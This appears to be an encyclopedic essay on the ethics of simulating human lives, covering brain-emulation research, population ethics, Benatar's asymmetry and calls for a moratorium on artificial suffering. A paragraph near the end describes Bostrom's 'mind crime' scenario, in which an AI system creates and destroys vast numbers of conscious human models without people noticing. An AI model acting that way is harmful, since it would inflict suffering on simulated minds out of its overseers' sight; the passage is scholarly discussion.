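# The ethics of simulating a person's life: whether creating a simulated mind is good, bad or neutral, and what is owed when the simulation ends

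## What it means to simulate a person's life

Simulating a person's life means running a computer program that produces the life of a human mind, including its perceptions, moods, thoughts and memories, from some starting point to some end. Nobody can do this today. Philosophers who ask whether it would be right draw on older debates about having children, death and the nature of mind. They disagree on whether creating such a life would be good, bad or neutral, and on what the creator would owe the person living it.

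A *simulated person* is a mind that exists only because a computer runs it. The *operator* is whoever creates, runs and pays for the simulation and can stop it. Like parents, operators decide whether to bring someone into existence, but they could also control most of what happens in that person's life and choose the day it ends.

### Four things called simulating a person

People use the phrase for at least four different undertakings, and the moral question concerns only two of them.

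The most familiar kind of simulation is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from text, imitating the way someone talks. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, gives the example of a model that learns from one person's diary. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a plausible memory, whereas a faithful copy of the brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

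A statistical model of a brain learns to predict measurements instead of sentences. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents one from Meta called TRIBE v2. It takes in film, sound and text and predicts what a brain scanner would record in someone watching or listening. The team trained it on scans of 25 people and tested it on 695 others, and its predictions came closer to a group's average response than most individual members' scans did. However, the scanner follows slow changes in blood flow and misses the millisecond firing of neurons, and d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the brain as a passive observer that never acts. Stanford scientists have a more ambitious plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that they will collect over five years (*Stanford initiative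 aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). A model that learns to reproduce recordings is still a predictor of recordings, however good it becomes, though the word "twin" suggests a second person.

A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who drew it in 2008. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, Max Schons, who led the survey, calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Copying neurons and their connections may be enough, or the emulation may also need hormones, the supporting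 cells around the neurons, or single molecules. In the ethical debate, an emulation is a simulated person made by copying the working structure of a particular biological brain. Such a person would begin with memories of a childhood lived in a biological body.

The last undertaking is to simulate a whole world with people born inside it. The program supplies their surroundings and bodies, and their nervous systems grow from infancy, so they remember nothing else. Building such a world would require a working account of how a brain develops and learns, which is itself difficult to produce, but it would not require scanning or mapping any individual's brain.

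The moral question concerns emulations and people born in simulated worlds. An act can be good or bad *for* someone only if there is someone there, and these two undertakings would reproduce the processes that go along with experience in us. That gives a serious reason to think that somebody would live the life from within. A program that matches a diarist's sentences or a patient's scans gives much less reason to think so, because its makers fitted it to the outward traces of a life. Perhaps some language models have experiences of another kind. Even then, they would not be the diarist's experiences, and switching off the imitation would not cut the diarist's life short. (The vocabulary is a trap here. What philosophers call a simulated person falls on the "emulation" side of the neuroscientists' line.)

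### Where brain emulation stands in late 2026

The nearest thing to an emulation with a body is a virtual fruit fly. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video in which the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean itself when simulated dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) repeated the company's description of it as a complete brain emulation in a virtual body.

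The older half of the system is the brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They built it from a connectome, a map of neural connections traced from electron microscope images. It has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals that reach it, slowly loses charge and fires when it crosses a threshold. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings and fitted only one number, the strength of a single connection. They tuned it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding organ fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model was right on 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions. Those tests used the model without a body, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the fly in the video.

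Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected this brain model to an existing body model with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, and output neurons then control things like speed, turning, grooming and feeding. The body's movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. Eon uses only a handful of the more than one thousand neurons that carry commands from brain to body in a biological fly. The leg movements come from separate controllers that learned to imitate walking flies. The visual part of the brain model becomes active but has almost no influence on what the fly does.

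The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected to the word "upload", which members of Eon had used for the company's simulated fruit fly. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model able to walk and groom by itself can make almost any input look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. It proposes a stricter test, in which the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Eon's own account concedes much of this, so the dispute is more about what to call the simulation than about what Eon built. The account describes the simulation as an integration of earlier work and denies that it proves wiring alone to be sufficient.

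Another gap matters more for the ethics of simulated lives. Eon Systems lists learning, internal states such as hunger, and plasticity (the change of connections through use) as "largely missing". The fly therefore has no lasting memory, and what happens to it barely affects how it responds later. Even someone who suspected that the model feels something would struggle to see it as having a life that can go better or worse over the years.

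In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links brain and body. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest such map so far by number of neurons. Within two weeks hobbyists had attached it to video games and a robot, and one commenter worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Mineault explains that the map records how many connections run from one neuron to another but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. In several of the demonstrations, a flexible program added on top of the map was mainly responsible for the behavior. These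 points are good evidence that no fly has been uploaded. Mineault may well be right about consciousness too, but that claim depends on a view about what consciousness requires, which a wiring diagram can't provide.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the new fly map. So far researchers have had to choose between detail and scale. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single connections measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains some 16,000 cells, and experts had checked only 104 of those in the first release by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a much larger model by Lu and colleagues, with the full 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections, running on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. But Lu and colleagues estimated its wiring from brain scans, in blocks three millimetres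 wide. The model therefore doesn't reproduce any actual person's connections, and it lacks whatever part of a person's memories depends on the exact pattern of wiring.

That model also ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain, so a simulated life of 80 years would take about 5,200 to 9,500 years to run. Philosophers call the time a simulated person experiences *subjective time*. It can run slower or faster than the operator's clock, and the simulated person need not notice the difference.

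Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". The obstacles go beyond money and computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so an emulator would have to infer what the cells do from their structure and chemistry. Scientists cited by the Allen Institute nevertheless think that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could come within three to eight years, and a human one in a few decades. The human forecast is less reliable because it depends on inferring function from structure, which nobody has yet done even in a mouse.

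### Moral status, welfare and a life worth living

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others must take its welfare into account. A car has no moral status, so someone who smashes it may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the car. A dog has moral status on most views, and an adult human does on nearly all. If a simulated person has moral status, the operator can wrong her directly, even if the law treats her as the operator's property and no one else knows she exists.

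*Welfare* is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A simulated life might be enormously useful to medicine and still go terribly for the person in it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Some say it is pleasant experience, some say it is getting what one wants, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one enjoys them. Suppose a simulated woman's closest friend is a scripted figure with no mind. She enjoys the friendship even though it isn't real, and whether she has lost anything depends on which theory is right.

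A *life worth living* contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. The definition covers the whole life, so a life with some dreadful years can still be worth living. So can a life that is much worse than an ordinary human one. Many arguments about creating people depend on whether a life will be worth living, but it is far from obvious how anyone could add up the good and the bad, especially in advance.

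### The grant case

Suppose that simulating a person's life is technically possible, and a research institute wins a grant to run one such life. The simulated woman grows up from infancy in a simulated world, and the institute plans for her to live 80 years. The funding ends after 30 years, when she is an adult with attachments and plans. The institute shuts down the simulation because of a budget she has never heard of, although nothing inside her world has gone wrong.

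The case contains three questions, which are easy to run together.

1. May the institute start the life? When it decides, there is no woman yet. Nobody can consent or refuse, and it is unclear whether anyone stands to gain or lose.
2. How must the life go? Once the program runs, the institute controls her surroundings, including how much pain, illness and grief they contain. It has to settle what it must spare her and whether it may let her suffer for the sake of research.
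3. May the institute stop the life? Now there is a particular person with a future that she expects to have. Much may depend on the manner of stopping. The institute could *pause* the program briefly, *archive* it by storing its full state for a possible restart, or *delete* that state for good.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think that the institute did wrong to start the life and would do a second wrong by ending it, just as parents who conceive a child recklessly are not then permitted to abandon it. Someone else may think it was good to start the life, because 30 good years are better than none, and still deny that the institute has any right to end it. The institute might argue that she would have had no life at all without the grant. That is true, and it bears on whether starting her life was acceptable. But it does not justify ending her life,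 because the same argument would let any parent end their child's life.

The arguments about creation in the next sections assume that the woman is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be her, and that her joys and pains are like ours. This is a large assumption, which a later section tests. People who agree that she feels can still disagree about whether it was good to make her, so this report treats the two questions separately. If the assumption is false, the program in the grant case contains no one who could be harmed when the money runs out and the institute switches it off.

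## The view that running the simulation is good

Suppose that the woman in the grant case is conscious and that her life goes well. A short argument leads from there to the conclusion that the institute does something good by running the program:

1. A life worth living is good in itself.
2. Adding such a life makes the world better, other things equal.
3. Whether the life runs on a brain or a computer makes no difference to its value.
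4. So running a simulated life that is worth living makes the world better, other things equal.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls the first two premises together the Simple View. On this view, every life worth living has value of its own and improves the world "in one way". The same life could still make the world worse in other ways, for instance by using up money. A critic can accept that the woman's life is good for her and still deny that it improves the world, a position a later section covers. Supporters usually answer by comparing a good life with one of unrelieved suffering. Nearly everyone agrees that such a life of suffering makes the world worse, although the sufferer would otherwise never have existed, so it would be odd if a good life could not make the world better.

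For the third premise, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers a principle that Bostrom had earlier proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material they run on, they have the same moral status. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, so it would not matter to the woman's moral status that a research institute made her. Both principles apply only if the beings have the same conscious experience, and they leave open whether a simulated person's experience is the same as a biological person's.

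### One life and a billion

The total view adds a measure of how much better the world becomes. It holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, writes the total as N × Q, the number of people times their average welfare. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 both come to 1,000, so the two outcomes are equally good. Extra welfare counts the same whether it goes to existing people or comes from adding new ones. Welfare need not mean pleasure. Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, refers to the quantity of "whatever makes life worth living".

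If each good year of the simulated woman's life counts as one unit of value, running all 80 years adds 80 units. If the institute stops after 30 years, it adds 30 units and forgoes 50, so starting her life was still better than leaving the computer idle. The institute could also have used 80 years of funding to run two women for 40 years each. That also adds 80 units, so on the total view, applied this simply, one 80-year life and two 40-year lives are equally good. Many people will feel that this sum omits something, and whether it does depends on what makes an early end bad for a person.

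A billion different lives of 80 good years would add 80 billion units. The billionth life adds exactly as much as the first. (Whether a billion identical lives would count a billion times is a separate problem.)

A number of that size is more plausible than it sounds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Participants in simulations are among the main contributors to the expected number because some unlikely scenarios include a great many of them. But Shiller counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals, personality and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems that do have experiences.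 The median estimate was that within five years of the first such system, they could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Many of these experts already took digital minds seriously, so the figure may well be too high.

A simulated mind that can fare well can also suffer. Caviola and Saad asked how digital minds would fare on balance after ten years. The answers leaned slightly positive, but 20 percent of respondents expected a negative balance. On the total view, a billion lives that are worse than nothing would be a catastrophe, so its supporters have reason to simulate good lives but no reason to favour simulation as such.

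### Minds that gain more from the same resources

If total welfare is what counts, it matters how much welfare a given amount of resources can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineered minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a *super-beneficiary*, and they describe nine ways to create one.

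Three of the routes don't require changing the mind itself. Operators can copy software as fast as they can build hardware for it, so a digital population could grow in years as much as a human one grows in centuries. Each mind could also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would yield 120 times as much life. Finally, computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than ours. But the human-scale brain model described earlier ran at least 65 times slower than a living brain.

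The remaining routes change what the mind is like. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and habituation, and an engineer could remove these limits so that good feelings filled much more of a life. An engineer might also make the best pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can bring a comparable gain.

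If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could instead create a mind with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. The designer could make the desires very strong, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that standard utility theory measures the strength of a desire only against the same agent's other desires, so comparing it with someone else's takes a further assumption. A mind might also have superhuman amounts of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Finally, a designer could choose the size of the minds. If welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to run a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds yield the most welfare, whereas a few giant minds do if it grows faster. It would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

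This is a problem for anyone defending the institute's project in particular, because the reasoning that makes it good to run one human life seems to make it even better to use the computing power for some other kind of mind. Most of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that the question would become pressing soon. The median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 7.5 percent of digital welfare would belong to minds with over a thousand times the human capacity. The most common answer was zero. Some doubted that welfare keeps pace with computing power, or that "a thousand times human capacity" means anything definite. Others thought that even a few such minds could account for nearly all welfare.

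In *How Much Should We Give a Joymachine?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asks what it would be like to live next door to joymachines. A joymachine feels joy a hundred times as intense as ours, a hundred times as fast and in a hundred times as many parallel streams, so it feels a million times as much joy per second. Hum is a joymachine who is otherwise as humanlike as possible and works as an accountant. Hum's pet, Sum, has almost no mental life beyond a plain buzz of pleasure. A $10 gift card buys either of them ten seconds of joy, which equals ten million seconds, or about 116 days, at the human rate. Schwitzgebel's figure of three thousand human lifetimes is far too high for the numbers in the example. Even so, spending $100 a day on gift cards would produce more than 1,100 years of human-level joy in a year.

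Schwitzgebel considers six responses, which range from giving all one's neighbours equal presents to spending all one's savings on the joymachines. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worst off, might give the joymachines less than other neighbours, since they already have so much. Schwitzgebel doesn't choose, and suggests that our intuitions may shift when we are deciding which beings to create. Hum and Sum feel the same amount of joy, so if welfare is only pleasure, creating one is as good as creating the other. People who would much rather create Hum must think that work, understanding and attachment add something to a life besides the pleasure they bring. If that is right, the institute has a stronger reason to simulate a human life than the pleasure in that life alone would provide.

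Robert Nozick raised the underlying worry in 1974 with "utility monsters", beings that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them all resources and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could still do extremely well if digital minds had made the world astronomically rich. Without that wealth the compromise fails, because 0.01 percent of a single research grant, for example, would do very little for anybody.

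### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view also comes from adding up welfare. In 1984 Parfit pointed out that the view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It follows because enough lives with a little welfare each can contain more welfare in total than a smaller number of very good lives.

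Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, derives it from three principles that look much weaker, using worlds of one million and 100 million people. Dividing those populations by a million gives worlds of one person and 100 people, a choice that a single operator could face.

| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
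|---|---|---|
| A | One person at level 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same person at level 101, and 99 others at level 1 | 200 |
| Z | The same 100 people, all at level 3 | 300 |

In A, one person has a splendid life. A+ is better than A, because that person's life improves and 99 other people have lives that are slightly worth living. Z, in which the same hundred people all have lives that are barely worth living, is better than A+, because their welfare is higher in total and on average and is shared more equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. So it would be better to run a hundred lives that are barely worth living than one splendid life.

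Huemer accepts this and distrusts the intuition against it. He argues that when we compare the worlds, we tend to imagine living in them ourselves, and that we are bad at grasping large numbers. Parfit replies that we needn't picture a vast number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. The hundred-person version also weakens Huemer's point about large numbers, since most people can picture a hundred people. But a life at level 3 is still hard to picture, and we may be imagining one that is bad.

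In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. Their reasons differ. Some regard the arguments for the conclusion as sound, and others doubt that "a life worth living" is defined well enough for anyone to judge it. Their agreement is a reason not to reject the total view outright, but it does not show that the view is true.

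Other philosophers calculate the value of a population differently. The average view ranks outcomes only by average quality of life, so running the woman's life would be good only if she fared better than the average of everyone else. The same life could then be good to run in a poor world and bad to run in a rich one. If the only person in the world were in agony, the average view would also count it an improvement to add a million people in very slightly milder agony. On variable value theories, each extra life adds less value as the population grows, so the billionth simulated life would add almost none. Parfit objects that this is implausible for suffering, because the millionth tormented person matters as much as the first, and that it is hard to justify a different rule for good lives.

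Critical-level theories count only the welfare above some positive level α, so the value of a world is N × (Q − α). If α is 5, world A, with its single splendid life, scores 95 and world Z scores −200, so A is better. But in an otherwise empty world, adding one person whose life is torture, at level −50, scores −55, while adding twenty-eight people at level 3, all glad to be alive, scores −56. The theory therefore ranks adding the tortured person as better, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. *Population Ethics* describes a version that replaces the level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. This version avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it makes worlds A and Z incomparable, so it no longer ranks A as better.

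Parfit's late proposal keeps the Simple View but denies that the values of lives can simply be summed. Each extra life worth living adds value, and that value does not shrink as the number of lives grows, yet no number of lives of much lower quality is better than many lives of high quality. The standard objection uses a chain of worlds, each with slightly worse lives and many more people than the one before. If every step is an improvement, the last world must be better than the first. Parfit answers that comparisons between very different things are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, although the first writer's life is plainly worse than the second's. Similarly, each world in the chain can be no worse than the one before even though the last is worse than the first. Parfit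 imagines the people in the last world, Z, as psychologically much simpler than us, with nothing bad in their lives and very little good. Simulated minds that need little computing power might be like that.

On the average and variable value theories, the value of the woman's life depends on how other people fare. According to the other replies, a sufficiently good life improves the world, but no number of mediocre lives is better than a few excellent ones. The repugnant conclusion is therefore a much stronger objection to filling a data centre with minds whose lives are barely worth living than to simulating one woman's 80 good years.

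### Whether "good" means "required"

The total view ranks outcomes, and total utilitarianism adds that we must always bring about the outcome with the greatest total. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) points out that this could require existing people to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰. Someone can find that requirement absurd and still think it good to create happy people.

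In *The "No Duty → No Good" Fallacy*, Chappell criticises the opposite mistake, the common argument that creating happy lives can't be good because we would then all have to have as many children as possible. Donating a kidney to save a dialysis patient is good, but nobody has a duty to do it. Chappell thinks there is likewise no duty to have children, because pregnancy and child-rearing are too demanding. Alex McLaughlin, whom Chappell had criticised, replied in the comments that the choice to have children shouldn't be morally judged at all, even when no duty is claimed, and that such judgement has helped to keep women subordinate.

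Neither point does much to excuse an operator from running a simulation, because running a program involves no pregnancy and a moral reason to run it intrudes on nobody's body. If computing became cheap enough, Chappell's explanation would give little reason to think that running the simulation is good but not required.

Pummer explains why creating a happy life can be good without being a duty, even when it burdens no one. Imagine a button that brings into existence a woman called Eve, who will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, with no sacrifice by anyone else. Eve's happiness counts in favour of pressing the button and helps to make it permissible. But if nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so nobody has a complaint. A drowning child does have a complaint against a bystander who walks past, and for Pummer this complaint, rather than the improvement in the world, makes rescue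 a duty. On this view, an operator who never starts a happy simulated life wrongs no one. People who believe that we must increase total happiness whenever doing so requires no sacrifice will disagree.

### What else the money could do

In *The argument from transfer*, Munthe accepts that it is wrong, other things equal, not to create someone whose life would be worth living, but argues that many people in the West ought to refrain from having children and care for destitute people instead. The same reasoning applies to simulated lives, because the institute's grant could have paid for other things. If the cost of simulating one such life would lift several existing people out of misery, the total view implies that the funder should help them instead.

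On today's hardware, the human-scale brain model would need more than 900,000 processor-years to run one subjective year, even at its best speed.

Falling costs could reverse the result. Once it is cheaper to run a good life than to save or improve one, the total view implies that money should go to creating new simulated people rather than helping the living poor. Many will see this as a reason to give existing people extra weight. Shulman and Bostrom find a milder policy plausible because population ethics is uncertain. Under it, even someone who thinks super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of resources would reserve at least some for existing humans. The comparison also depends on what the funder would otherwise have done. If the grant can only go to research, the realistic alternative is another experiment.

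### The value of what the institute learns

The research institute running the simulation presumably hopes to learn something from it, perhaps how a personality forms or how an illness develops, and that knowledge could help many people. This benefit is separate from the good of the woman's own life.

Karnofsky writes in *Digital People FAQ* that studying detailed digital copies of people could still shed light on human nature and behaviour even if the copies were not conscious, although less would be at stake overall. The scientific case for the grant could therefore hold even if the simulation were not conscious. But the claim that the simulation was good for its own sake would fail, because it depends entirely on the woman having a life.

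The two goods can also conflict, since raising her without companions might teach the institute more than letting her thrive. They grow at different rates too. The hundredth similar life may teach researchers almost nothing, but on the total view it is worth as much as the first. By the time the funding ends, the institute may have learned all it set out to learn and so have no scientific reason to keep running the program, even though the woman could still have 50 good years ahead of her.

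## The view that it is bad because of the suffering

The woman in the grant case would not have been happy for all of the 50 years she loses. Even a good human life contains illness, disappointment and the deaths of loved ones, and a simulated life like ours would too. On the total view, the value of a life is the good in it minus the bad. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, either because pain counts against creating someone in a way that pleasure can't offset, or because some suffering is so terrible that nothing can make up for it. Others accept the subtraction but worry that an operator could badly misjudge the result.

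### Benatar's asymmetry

The broadest argument implies that creating anyone, simulated or not, harms that person. The philosopher David Benatar defends it in *Every Conceivable Harm* with a four-part comparison, applied here to the woman in the grant case.

| | If she exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1. Pain is present, which is bad | 3. Pain is absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
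| Pleasure | 2. Pleasure is present, which is good | 4. Pleasure is absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

The entries on the right are comparisons with those on the left. Absent pain is better than the pain she would have felt, and absent pleasure is no worse than the pleasure she would have had, because nobody is deprived of it. Taking each row separately, Benatar concludes that never existing is better in one respect and worse in none, so coming into existence is a harm "irrespective of how much pain and pleasure" the person will experience.

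Benatar applies this even to a life of perfect bliss interrupted by a single pinprick. If the bliss is worth a million units and the pinprick subtracts one, ordinary addition makes the life 999,999 units better than not existing. Benatar rejects this sum because it gives the missing bliss a value of zero, which already assumes that having the bliss is an advantage over never existing. He counts only the pinprick as a difference between the two outcomes, so he concludes that existence harms this person, though very slightly. In later work he accepts that the size of the harm affects whether creating someone is wrong, so an institute with a good reason to simulate such a life might be allowed to do so.

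*Reply to Benatar* (Brown, 2013) quotes and objects to Benatar's claim that a life with only good in it, without even a pinprick of pain, "is neither a harm nor a benefit". On this view, 30 painless years and 80 painless years would each be exactly as good for a woman as never existing, and so exactly as good as each other. Yet 80 happy years are plainly better for her than 30.

Benatar accepts the asymmetry because he thinks it best explains four common judgments. The first, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, is that we must not create people who will be miserable but have no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that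 the child never existed. The fourth is that we are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but not about the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, asks for whom the absence of pain is good. A world without the woman's pain may be a better world, but it isn't better for her, since she is never in it. And an act harms someone only if it is worse for that person. Benatar answers that the absence is good when we judge by the interests of the person who would have existed. Harman points out that, by the same standard, the absence of the woman's happiness is bad, because that happiness would have been good for her.

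Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four claims but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows. For Draper, pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. If the institute runs a happy life, the woman's pleasure has value, and existing looks better for her. If it never runs her life, only the pain she avoids matters, so never existing looks better. Draper gives neither way of judging priority and concludes that the two outcomes cannot be ranked from the woman's point of view. On this account, running her life does not harm her, but the institute can't claim to have benefited her either.

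These objections make it hard to maintain that every life is a harm. They do not refute the common judgments, and most people will still think that misery is a stronger reason against creating someone than happiness is a reason for it. The asymmetry also would not excuse the institute for stopping the program. Once the woman exists, losing happiness deprives her, so its absence is no longer harmless under Benatar's fourth claim.

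### Suffering that happiness cannot make up for

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. According to the strictest, negative utilitarianism, we should minimise suffering, and happiness has no weight of its own. On more moderate threshold views, the joys of a life can make up for its ordinary pains, but some suffering, such as prolonged torture, is so bad that no amount of happiness can compensate for it.

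A threshold is most plausible when the happiness and the suffering belong to different people. If an operator runs a billion simulated lives and only one in 100,000 contains torment that nothing else in that life redeems, 10,000 people are still tormented. The others may be delighted to exist, but their delight does nothing for the 10,000. And if the operator had never run the simulations, the happy people would not have existed to miss out on their happiness.

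The case is less clear within one life, because the same woman suffers and enjoys the good years. People sometimes go through terrible pain and say afterwards that their lives were worth it, though during the pain they might have given up all their future happiness to make it stop. Someone who holds a threshold view trusts the judgment people make in agony, but it is hard to say why that should always outweigh the judgment they make later, when they consider their whole lives.

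The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would favour painlessly ending a very happy world to prevent a single pinprick. BLTC Research, an organisation that campaigns for the abolition of suffering, replies that classical utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and pain equally, faces a similar objection. If all the pleasure and pain in the world were exactly balanced, one more pinprick would make the total negative, and a classical utilitarian with the power to end the world would have to end it. But classical utilitarianism has this result only when pleasure and pain are almost exactly balanced, while negative utilitarianism has it however happy the world is.

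Threshold views avoid the pinprick objection but have trouble with cases near the threshold. Suppose that no amount of happiness can make up for an hour of a certain torture, but enough happiness can make up for an hour of slightly milder torture. Then a barely noticeable difference in pain matters more than any amount of joy. A defender can make the threshold vague, but must still explain how a series of tiny steps leads from pain that happiness can outweigh to pain that it never can. Even so, it is easier to believe that our account of the threshold is wrong than that enough happy strangers make it acceptable to create people for a life of torture.

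### The risk of a large mistake

One can reject both of these positions and still think that nobody should run the program yet. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. The date is provisional because Metzinger also wants a research programme on consciousness and suffering during the ban, and its findings could end the ban early or extend it. The ban would clearly cover the institute in the grant case, which sets out to create a conscious person.

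Metzinger argues that we should never risk increasing suffering in the universe without very good reasons. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. The harm could also be vast and irreversible. More than 108 billion humans have lived, and self-conscious machines may one day far outnumber them. Metzinger thinks evolution has already produced one explosion of suffering on Earth and that we should not risk a second.

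Metzinger lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. It must also experience those states as immediately real, without being able to recognize them as representations in its own mind. Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, but a simulated person with a mind like ours meets all four, and an engineer who blocked one would no longer be simulating an ordinary human life. Metzinger also mentions the suffering that comes from insight into "the absurdity of one's own existence as a mere research tool", which the woman might feel if she learned about the grant.

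*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that the call for a ban is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error, treating one kind of thing as if it were another. It describes Metzinger as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. Metzinger more cautiously warns of a risk that nobody can yet measure, and stresses that machines might suffer in ways that humans can't imagine. Metzinger also raises a more serious difficulty, which is that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering could be what first produces it.

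Metzinger assumes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, so a supporter of the total view may object that a ban also delays good lives. That delay seems a small loss, because an operator can still run good lives after 2050 and may know much better by then whether they are good, whereas nobody can undo a life of agony.

Speed and copying make the risk worse. The pain a fault causes, measured in years of life, is the time until an operator corrects it, multiplied by the speed of the simulation and the number of copies. For example, a fault that puts a simulated person in constant pain at six on Friday evening might go uncorrected for 62 hours, until the staff return at eight on Monday morning.

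| Speed compared with a living brain | Copies running | Total pain before the staff return |
|---|---|---|
| 65 times slower | 1 | 57 minutes |
| The same | 1 | 62 hours |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 | 7 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 7,000 years |

The top row uses the best speed of the human-scale brain model described earlier, and the bottom row assumes that each copy counts separately, which some philosophers dispute. An alarm would help, but at a thousand times normal speed, an engineer who took one minute to react would still leave the simulated person in pain for almost 17 hours.

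The institute in the grant case knows that it is dealing with a person, but suffering could also occur in a computer without anyone having meant to simulate one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term *mind crime* for serious wrongs that an AI system commits against minds inside its own computations. To predict how humans behave, a very capable system might model them in such detail that the models become conscious. It could create trillions of them, study their responses to different situations, and destroy them once it had learned enough, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. This harm would be harder for people to notice than harm in the outside world, because the victims might leave behind only a few files, or nothing.

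### Replaying a real life

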